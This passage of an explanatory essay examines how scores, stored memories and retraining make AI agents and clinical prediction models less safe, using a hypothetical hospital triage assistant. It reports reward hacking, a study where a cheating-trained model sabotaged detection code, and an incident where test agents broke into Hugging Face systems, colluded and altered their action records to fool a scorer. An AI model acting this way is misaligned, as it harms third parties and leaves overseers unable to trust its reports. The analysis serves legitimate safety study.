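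As a simple remedy, the researchers told the models to treat the memories as references rather than rules, and to decide independently on the facts of the current case. On average, unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. That is a useful gain for one added instruction, but the instruction did not change the misleading records or the definition of success that had produced them.

### When the feedback is accurate

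A score can be true as far as it goes and still leave something out. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, describe how many agents with memories decide what to keep. After a task, the agent stores its strategy if

r > δ

where r is the score for the task and δ (delta) is the pass mark. The rule sets a minimum for success but no minimum for safety, honesty or privacy. A careless shortcut that reaches the right answer passes as easily as a careful method.

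To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave agents a series of ordinary problems in mathematics, science, coding and tool use. The only feedback was whether each final answer was correct, and it was always accurate. The researchers tested the agents separately for safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness. They report that as the memories grew, task performance generally rose while trustworthiness tended to fall, although it fluctuated in some subjects. They also suggest that a memory could fill up almost entirely with untrustworthy shortcuts, but this is a mathematical limit of their model and depends on shortcuts continuing to score higher than sound methods.

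Their own system, TAME, attaches a warning to each stored strategy and estimates how useful the strategy has been. When the agent uses a strategy, the system changes the estimate Q to

Q + αc(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much the strategy contributed, and α (alpha) sets the step size. A new strategy starts at Q = 0.5.

In the hospital, suppose α is 0.1 and the note "chest tightness after stress, routine" contributes fully to ten calls with good ratings. Its estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.83. In the eleventh call the patient dies, and the hospital finds out and records a failure. The estimate falls to 0.74, so the note still ranks well above a new one. The formula treats a death like any other failure, which is the same fault as in the ratings example. The assistant could learn only from the attached warning that this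 note is more dangerous than its record suggests, so safety depends heavily on whether the model that writes the warnings detects the danger.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

An agent with a memory can at least read its records critically. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the score, and it reinforces a loophole as much as a clever solution if both earn the same reward.

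OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Its newer examples involve more skill. In one, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package, and the agent used a flaw in the testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its own submission and received a high reward.

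Cheating of this kind may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had learned only from text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick is to make the program exit early with a code that the test software counts as a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing tasks on which these tricks would work.

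The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims and sometimes reasoned privately about harmful goals while giving a reassuring answer. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Three remedies worked better. The first was to prevent the cheating, the second was to use a wider range of situations in safety training, and the third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in almost every attempt, but its misbehaviour elsewhere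 fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules.

The experiment shows that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour. It does not measure how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. Inoculation also does not correct the original fault. That may be tolerable in a coding exercise, but a triage assistant that kept reassuring heart-attack patients to get better ratings would be dangerous even if it did everything else perfectly.

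### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. In each task, an agent had to use one specified flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

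METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to achieve. METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

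Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's report estimates that roughly 30–40% of ExploitGym targets could not be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An agent that honestly gave up on an impossible task would score zero, so cheating had a higher expected score if it had any chance of success.

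Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive that check. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

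Earlier reports described a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still lists the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Both motives could have played a part, since different agents pursued different aims. METR's account better explains why agents that already had their flags kept going, and why many that were confident their tasks were impossible joined in.

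OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. It looked only at the flag, so the agents could have had full marks from the start, and the attack gained them nothing. A designer who examined only the scoring code would have missed the cause of this behaviour, because the agents were responding to scoring rules they had inferred from a published paper.

METR also found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. Every stated reason was to deceive the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

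The investigators could not read every transcript, so these findings depend partly on analysis by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, although they noticed no case of this.

### What training contributed to the incident

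The evidence that training caused this behaviour is weaker than the evidence of what the agents did. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. For example, the agents searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI concludes that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the July tests.

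That caution is appropriate. The cheating came first and resembled what happened in July, but OpenAI describes no comparison with an otherwise identical model whose training had not rewarded cheating. Anthropic's researchers could make such a comparison because they could vary the training and observe the difference. OpenAI also believes that the agents' unauthorised communication began with training that taught models to work together, but this too is an inference from what the model had learned before.

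METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. It also could not run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The agents tried to alter the records of their actions but not the records of their reasoning, which a scorer might also have read. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for their written reasoning, so METR guesses that the agents may have learned in training that scorers ignore it. METR adds that they could equally have got this idea from the ExploitGym paper.

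The test conditions also strongly affected whether the behaviour appeared, whatever training had contributed. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into whether specific training runs reinforce such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies address the cause.

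### Repairing the score

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups the structural remedies into three kinds: limiting how far training can push a model towards the score, updating the evaluator as the model changes, and giving the model more detailed feedback. The survey treats it as inevitable that a model strongly optimised against a fixed evaluator will exploit flaws in the score. That seems right for ratings and similar indirect measures, but it matters less for a system like AlphaProof, whose proof checker measures almost exactly what its designers want.

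Limits on training often work by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. The system then maximises

E[R] − β × D

where E[R] is the average reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

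Suppose the triage assistant originally reassures 10% of a group of callers and refers the rest, and that reassurance is rated 0.08 higher than referral. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the assistant learns to reassure about 20% of them. With β = 0.01, it reassures 99.7%. A strong penalty limits the damage while the hospital looks for the fault in its score, but it also limits any improvement the assistant might learn, and it doesn't change which action scores higher.

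Updating the evaluator means finding the loopholes that the current version of the system exploits, then closing them. A nurse could review some of the assistant's best-rated calls every month, since exploiting a loophole would raise a call's rating. If she notices that the assistant has stopped asking about arm pain, the hospital can add a penalty for skipping the question. The assistant may then ask the question and ignore the answer, so she would have to keep checking. An AI evaluator could review far more calls, but it has its own biases.

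The most direct way to fix the fault is to give more detailed feedback. The hospital could phone callers two days later and count a missed emergency as −100, as in the example above. Similarly, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

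If a model facing an impossible task earns a reward of v for stopping and an average of s for cheating, it does better to stop whenever v is greater than s. But if the grader gave v for stopping on every task, the model would also do better to give up on a difficult task whenever v was greater than g, its chance of solving that task honestly. The grader must therefore reward stopping only when the task is impossible. METR notes that this can be hard to establish in ExploitGym, whose developers included the impossible tasks by accident.

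## Errors that are stored, reused and reproduced

Any score lets some wrong answers through. If the system discards each case afterward, a wrong answer affects one person. If it stores the case for later use, the wrong answer becomes an example for the next similar case, whose result may be stored too. This copying of a stored error into later tasks is called *error propagation*.

### How one bad record leads to others

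Suppose the triage assistant looks up one stored call before each decision. After a good record it sorts 5% of callers wrongly, because some calls are hard. After a bad record it usually repeats the mistake, and its error rate is 80%. These numbers are illustrative. If m is the share of bad records in the store, and the search is equally likely to return any record, the overall error rate is

e = 0.05 × (1 − m) + 0.80 × m = 0.05 + 0.75m

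If the hospital stores every call, a share e of the new records is bad. An assistant that starts with only good records makes 5% errors. Once its own calls have replaced those records, m is 5% and the error rate is 8.75%. After the next replacement it is 11.6%, then 13.7%. The rise stops when new records are exactly as bad as old ones:

m = 0.05 + 0.75m, so m = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

The error rate is then also 20%, four times what it was at the start. It quadruples because each mistake causes an average of 0.75 further mistakes, each of these causes another 0.75, and 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … adds up to 4. If the assistant made errors 95% of the time after a bad record, the error rate would be ten times the starting rate, or 50%.

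The share of bad records rises more slowly if the hospital keeps its old records. If it starts with 100 good ones, the share reaches 10% after about 1,500 calls and only 18% after a million. A one-month trial at 200 calls a day would end at about 13%, so the hospital would see only part of the increase.

Now suppose a filter removes 80% of bad records and keeps all the good ones. Out of every 100 calls, 100e are bad and 20e of those get through, so the share of bad records among those stored is

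m = 0.2e / (1 − 0.8e)

Substituting this into e = 0.05 + 0.75m gives 0.8e² − 0.89e + 0.05 = 0, and the solution below 1 is e ≈ 0.059. The error rate settles near 6%, and about 1.2% of the records are bad. The filter is imperfect, but it prevents most of the damage because it interrupts the copying of errors each time a new record arrives.

This holds only if the errors the filter misses are spread evenly. If it catches every error except those about chest pain, and the search returns chest-pain records for chest-pain calls, the share of bad records among those records will still climb to 20%. This is a risk when a language model checks its own work, because it may approve a mistake for the same reason it made it.

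### Experiments on storing and deleting records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four storage policies on three agents. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified the type of attack behind a sample of network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 prepared examples, then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

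Under the first policy, the memory stayed fixed. Under the second, the agent stored everything it did. Under the other two, it stored only results that passed a check, either by a language model or against the known correct answer. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
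| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Automatic selection | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents, although for network intrusion it trailed the fixed memory by only three cases in 1,200. The driving agent did better with 180 good examples than with over 2,000 mixed ones. Automatic selection helped the driving agent less than a good filter should. The test measured how far a path was from the correct one, but the judge had to check that the path led roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. A poor path could therefore pass and become an example.

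The paper calls its strict policy human evaluation, but no people took part. The researchers simulated the human judge by checking each result against the answer key, using the same standard they used to score the agents. The 50.94% for driving is therefore what an agent could reach with a reviewer who always knows the answer, whereas a nurse reviewing the triage assistant's files often doesn't know it.

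Another experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives more direct evidence of copying. They let the driving agent retrieve the same examples as before but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and it immediately did better. Under the store-everything and automatic policies, its advantage over the normal agent kept growing, as it would if errors were accumulating in the normal agent's memory. Under strict selection, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the normal agent was slightly ahead. The researchers also found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This helps when the stored answer is right, but a bad record does the most harm on the tasks it matches best.

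Deleting records improved accuracy only when the judge was reliable. The researchers removed a record once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. With the strict judge, accuracy on network intrusion rose from 63.33% to 67.67%. With the automatic judge, it fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below the result for a memory that never changed. A weak judge does harm both by letting in bad records and by deleting good ones.

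Xiong and colleagues tested how the policies cope with changing work by sorting the hospital-record and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and giving the agents one group after another. Strict selection, with or without deletion, performed about as well as it had when the tasks came in mixed order. For driving, strict selection without deletion did slightly better than the mixed-order version they used for comparison. They did not include an agent that stored everything, so the test cannot show whether a change of tasks makes indiscriminate storage worse. The test also changed only the order of the tasks, not the right answers. An outbreak that turns mild breathlessness into an emergency would be harder to handle, because records that were correct when the assistant stored them would become wrong.

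Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The researchers repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends, but the repeats compared fixed memory with strict selection and left out the store-everything policy. It is therefore uncertain how readily a current model copies a bad record, and the 80% in the illustrative model could be too high or too low.

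A stored error can also affect repeated decisions about one patient. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared predictions based on an intensive-care patient's current condition with predictions made when the model was also given its own previous assessment. Across 4,444 assessments, including the previous one made the prediction less accurate in 46.7% of cases and more accurate in 28.8%. In one comparison, AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, still rose slightly, from 0.574 to 0.582. A hospital that tracked only AUC could have concluded that giving the model its previous assessments improved its predictions.

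### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a false lesson from the triage assistant's files may not be enough, because the transcripts of calls in which the assistant used it are still there (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026, *More Memory, Worse Agents*). Suppose a nurse deletes the lesson "chest tightness after stress is routine" after the assistant has used it in 40 calls. In those calls, the assistant asked about stress, skipped the question about arm pain and put the callers on the routine list. When it next summarises its chest-pain calls, it has 40 examples in which nobody asked about arm pain and no problem came to light, and it may write a new lesson with the same fault.

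Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. Error propagation requires the agent to retrieve the faulty record, but reproduction can happen after the record has been deleted, because the actions it caused are still on file. The nurse's deletion also does not remove any other lessons the assistant had already drawn from those 40 calls.

The researchers split the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that a new summary draws on at least one call shaped by a faulty lesson. Let α be the chance that such a summary produces another faulty lesson, and η (eta) the chance that the system then stores it. The chance that one round of summarising adds a faulty lesson is at least

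q × α × η

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 90%, that is 18% per round. Deleting the original lesson might not change any of these numbers. The hospital could lower η by checking new lessons before it stores them. It could bring q to zero by excluding all 40 calls from future summaries, but it would need a log of which lessons were in the assistant's context during each call. Anthropic's log traces an entry back to the session that produced it, and this repair would also require a record linking the entry to the later calls that had it in context. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory would also remove the 40 calls, along with everything useful the assistant had learned since then.

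The argument that stored errors lead to new ones is stronger than the evidence for it. Wang and colleagues counted a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a harmful "parent" were more likely to be harmful, and in one the difference was 55 percentage points. But some lessons may look harmful only because agents retrieve them for difficult tasks, and other lessons drawn from the same tasks would then look harmful too. The researchers say their audit cannot establish a cause. A better test would be to rerun the 40 calls without the faulty lesson and compare the summaries of the two sets of transcripts.

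### Lessons that last for one task

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent stores no lessons. It keeps only its trajectories and their outcomes, and retrieves similar past attempts when a new task arrives. It can read these records as they are, extract useful actions from successes, draw up a broader plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures. When the task ends, it discards any guidance it wrote.

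The agent chooses among these options by how well each has worked on up to ten similar tasks. For each option it computes

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of past tasks retrieved and n is how many of them used that option. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. The second term favours options with little evidence, so that the agent doesn't abandon one after a single bad result. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, with a deduction of 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the language model.

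Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated household task, heating an egg and putting it on the table. The agent has records of three failed attempts at similar tasks. In one, it tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. Warnings have the highest total, so it writes a rule against heating anything it isn't holding. It then completes the task, deletes the rule and keeps a record of what it did.

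The researchers tested the design with three language models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments, all simulated in text. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it new tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with temporary lessons (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
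| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and stored lessons | 49.3% |

Agents that kept both trajectories and lessons did worse on average than agents that kept only trajectories. In a closer comparison, the researchers had agents write the same kinds of guidance but varied whether they stored it. Agents that discarded the guidance did better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, agents succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when they discarded it and 26.7% when they stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model at these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Storing lessons therefore seems to do more harm when the model that writes them is weaker, though two models are too few to be sure.

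Lessons can still help when they are correct. On 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct lessons, 23% with none and 20% with deliberately false ones. The difference between no lessons and false ones is about one task, much smaller than the benefit of correct lessons. In the shopping tasks, an agent that kept only lessons succeeded 38.7% of the time, and 46.0% when GPT-5.5 checked the lessons before they were stored. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Evidently, lessons approved by a strong model were not useful in every task where the search returned them.

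Anti-Persistence stops a faulty lesson from being reused directly, but the lesson can still influence later guidance through stored trajectories. Temporary guidance shapes what the agent does, the agent stores a record of it, and the next piece of guidance may come from that record. In the hospital, the assistant would still have the 40 transcripts and could derive the same false rule from them on every chest-pain call. The design also relies on outcomes being recorded correctly. If the file marks a missed heart attack as a success, the assistant will look for useful actions in it instead of writing a warning.

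Discarding lessons also makes them harder to check, a disadvantage in a dangerous task that a test in simulated kitchens would not reveal. A nurse can read a stored lesson and delete it before it affects anyone, but if the assistant writes a lesson during a call and deletes it at the end, she can check it only if the hospital keeps a copy that the assistant cannot retrieve.

### Tools reused in the wrong place

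The same problem affects agents that save the programs they write. A script relies on the assumptions of the task it was written for, but the agent that reuses it later may see only its name and a short description. Suppose the triage assistant writes a script that converts an adult's pulse into a risk score, then uses it when a mother calls about her newborn. A pulse of 70 is normal for an adult but alarmingly slow for a newborn, so the script, working just as it does for adults, returns a low risk score for a baby who may need urgent help.

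Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse with 25 pairs of tasks and eight language models. In each pair, the first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but required more care. For example, the archive might contain a file whose name was designed to overwrite part of the computer's system. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

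In 34.5% of cases on average, the tool itself was unsafe. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without doing a check that the new task required. Inspecting each tool when the agent creates it would therefore miss nearly half of these failures.

These rates are rough because there were only 25 cases, so each counts for 4 percentage points, and because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results, including its own. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might also have left out the necessary check, so reuse may not explain every failure. Many of the cases involved possible attackers. In one that did not depend on a hostile file, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data. The tool looked for a fixed list of items, including names and phone numbers. The agent later used it on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify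 a patient.

Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for known weaknesses before storing it, then having a language model check whether the tool is safe for each new use. They did not test either step. The second step would address the pulse script, provided the model knew the patient was a newborn.

### Predictions that change their own future data

The feedback loops described so far involve an agent's own files. A clinical prediction model can create a loop even if it has no memory, because doctors act on its predictions and developers later retrain it on the patients' outcomes. In the pneumonia data, doctors' own judgement had made asthma look safe. Once a model is in use, its correct warnings can also make a dangerous condition look safe in the data used to retrain it.

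A model that is retrained after it has been put to use can stop giving a useful warning because the warning worked, even if the model made no mistake. In an invented example, 1,000 hospital patients have the same worrying pattern of vital signs, and 300 of them would deteriorate without extra care. A model trained before anyone used it puts their risk at 30% and warns the doctors about all of them. The doctors prevent half of the 300 cases, so 150 patients deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on these results, and it learns that the risk is 15%. If it issues a warning only above 20%, the doctors get no warning about the next 1,000 such patients, and 300 of them deteriorate.

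In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse mathematically what happens when a hospital replaces a risk score that already guides treatment. The old score has influenced the outcomes in the new training data, so the new score gives wrong probabilities. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this danger as "updating away useful signals" and calls for methods that can distinguish the effect of treatment from a real change in the patients.

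Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the effect for a real system in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. CHARTwatch, in use at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020, warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive warnings and surveyed the clinicians who received them. The clinicians had expected 36 of the warnings, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, and they were more likely to act when they agreed.

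The researchers then simulated repeated retraining, assuming that a warning saved the patient in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. They considered 10% closest to what they had observed at the hospital. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. The result is therefore less reassuring for a hospital that retrains every few months for years than for one that updates the model once. The losses would also be larger for a more effective warning system, since it would prevent more of the outcomes it needs to learn from.

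Colacci and colleagues also tried removing from the training data every patient who had triggered a warning and then not deteriorated, and they report that this may help. But most of those patients would have been fine anyway. If treatment saves 10% of the 300 patients in the example above, 270 deteriorate and 730 do not. Removing the 730 discards 30 misleading cases and 700 correct ones, so the model learns from data in which everyone who triggered a warning deteriorated. It could then greatly overstate patients' risk while still ranking them well, and AUC would not reveal the error.

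**False warnings that come true** produce a different feedback loop. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The doctors move him to palliative care, and he dies. His file now supports the prediction, so retraining strengthens the error. The model may even seem to improve when measured against the hospital's records.

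The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 records from a public intensive-care dataset. Their model predicted death within 48 hours, and they updated it every year from 1999 to 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm leads to a death. Even a low false-alarm rate then does great damage when deaths are rare. If 1% of patients would die anyway and the model raises a false alarm for 1% of the others, the model causes almost half of the recorded deaths.

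Choosing the warning threshold by F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, gave a false-alarm rate of 19% in the study's data. A stricter threshold cut the rate to 9%, and after the first few years of updates, the model that used it ranked patients better on average. Smaller neural networks also deteriorated less than large ones, especially at high false-alarm rates, because a large network can fit the corrupted outcomes more closely.

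In simulations by Adam and colleagues, human correction limited a model's deterioration more than a stricter alarm threshold did. They compared a model with a 10% false-alarm rate, whose false alarms were all recorded as true, with a model with a 20% rate, whose false alarms were recorded as true only half the time. Both initially corrupted about the same number of records, but the second deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while the simulated people corrected errors at random, including those the model was most confident about. Real doctors may correct fewer of these confident errors, because they are most likely to believe very confident warnings.

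A hospital cannot detect either loop in a silent trial, because nobody sees the model's predictions and so they do not change anyone's care. It may also be slow to detect them once doctors start using the model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a monitor that looked for a decline in a model's accuracy while doctors trusted the model to different degrees. In one simulation, trust made little difference to how soon the monitor raised an alarm. In another, trust delayed the alarm substantially, because treatment decisions left the monitor with more patients whose risk had changed only slightly.

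One model can also distort the data for another. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes a simulation study at Mount Sinai in New York. The study considered a hospital that already uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the model's warnings prevent sepsis, they also prevent some deaths. Developers who then build a model to predict death will train it on data from patients whose risk the warnings had lowered, even though they may never have looked at the sepsis model. The study therefore recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

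With such a record, the hospital could exclude the callers whom the triage assistant had sent to a nurse, or give them less weight in retraining. It would still not know which of them would have recovered without seeing the nurse. To estimate that, it could withhold the assistant's advice on a small random group of calls and let the nurses sort them as they did before. This is easier to defend than withholding treatment, but only while the nurses are about as safe without the assistant as with it.

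## How routine work can make a system less cautious

An agent can become less careful even if every record in its memory is correct and came from a harmless task. Suppose the hospital also lets the triage assistant book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. After a month it has 3,000 records of such jobs, and in nearly all of them it did what the caller wanted, because nearly all the requests were reasonable. Then a woman asks for a month's supply of a strong painkiller, nine days after her last one. The assistant retrieves records of three similar requests, and in each it found the patient's file, checked the dose and placed the order.

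The records contain thousands of examples of how to complete an order and very few of when to stop. If the assistant rightly stopped one request in 500, six of the 3,000 records show it stopping, and three records picked at random would include one of those six only 0.6% of the time. A search by similarity could find one more often, but only if the woman's request looks more like those six than like the thousands of ordinary orders.

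### Harmful requests after harmless work

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in seven language models, using web tasks and simulated household jobs. The agents built their memories only from harmless tasks, and the models' weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the share they carried out.

In the offline version, a system called Agent Workflow Memory extracted reusable procedures from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks, and the researchers then froze the memory. They tested web agents on the 100 harmful tasks of BrowserART and 657 cases from Agent-SafetyBench, and household agents on 269 hazardous instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each model carried out without and with the memory.

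| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
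| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Some of the individual increases could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, carried out six more tasks on BrowserART, which raised its rate from 17% to 23%. But all 21 rates rose, and if each had been equally likely to rise or fall, the odds of that would be about 1 in 2 million. The results are not independent, since four of the models belong to one family and all seven faced the same tasks. The true odds are therefore less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Developers have since replaced all seven models with newer ones, which may respond differently.

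The online version used ReasoningBank, which writes short lessons after each task and keeps adding to them. The harmful share rose early and then stayed above its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's harmful share on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a small increase for a run that long, but it never returned to its starting level.

### Why harmless lessons had this effect

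In one household task, an agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It had retrieved three lessons from earlier work, all sensible but none about fire: activate key components such as lighting, locate objects before moving them, and break a task into small steps. It cited all three, then planned to pick up the candle, light it and place it in the cabinet.

Three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and assigned each a main cause. In some, as with the candle, the lessons encouraged an action that is safe in one place and dangerous in another. In others, they encouraged a general habit of working through the steps, which led one agent to open a cabinet and break a window. In the rest, the lessons helped the agent write its plan in the required format, which it had previously failed to do, so these cases had little to do with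 caution.

These format cases complicate the household results, because an agent that fails to produce a usable plan counts as safe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they made up 38.9% of the changed responses. The published percentages are consistent with 14 format cases among 36 changed responses, and the model's total in the online test rose by only 18 harmful tasks. Much of that increase may therefore be regained competence. On BrowserART, format explained at most 17.4% of the changes for any model, so the web results are better evidence of lost caution.

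A longer prompt can also make a model follow its instructions less reliably, whatever the added text contains. To rule out length as the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and padded the agent's instructions to the same average length. With five models, the share of harmful tasks carried out returned almost to its level without memory. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful tasks without memory, 51% with online memory and 38% with padding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

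The content of the added text therefore mattered much more than its length. The control is not quite perfect, because several printed examples include an instruction to discuss each lesson "and then take action", which the printed padding lacks. A test that kept this instruction but used irrelevant lessons would show whether the instruction contributed.

GPT-4o agents also behaved less safely on web tasks when they retrieved more lessons, and Qwen3-14B did worse on household tasks with seven or nine lessons than with one or three. A hospital could reduce the effect by having the assistant retrieve fewer notes, but it would lose some of their help.

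### Storing refusals as well

Real agents receive some harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones and controlled what the agent remembered of them. When the agent stored only cases where it complied, it became less safe over time. Storing refusals largely prevented this decline, even when the agent also stored cases where it complied. However, it then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of them. All four models in this test showed the same trade-off.

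In the hospital, refusing a reasonable request can be dangerous too. An assistant with several stored records of refusing early painkiller orders might also refuse a man who asks for insulin early because his supply has spoiled in the heat. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that stored refusals help the assistant catch ten more of them but make it refuse an extra 1% of the rest. It would wrongly refuse about 100 more people to stop ten more harmful requests. This may be acceptable if a pharmacist reviews each refused request within minutes, but not if the man goes without insulin.

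### Lost refusals in coding agents

Shao and colleagues found a much larger effect in SE-Agent, the coding agent that distils strategies from past attempts. They ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, let it build its memory over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, and then asked it to write malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests before it had a memory and 54.4% afterwards, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases after it had built its memory, it neither refused nor produced a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in working malicious code.

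Nobody had rewarded this agent for harmful work, unlike the service agent, which earned high ratings by giving refunds. When the researchers told it to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9% and the attack success rate fell to 13.1%.

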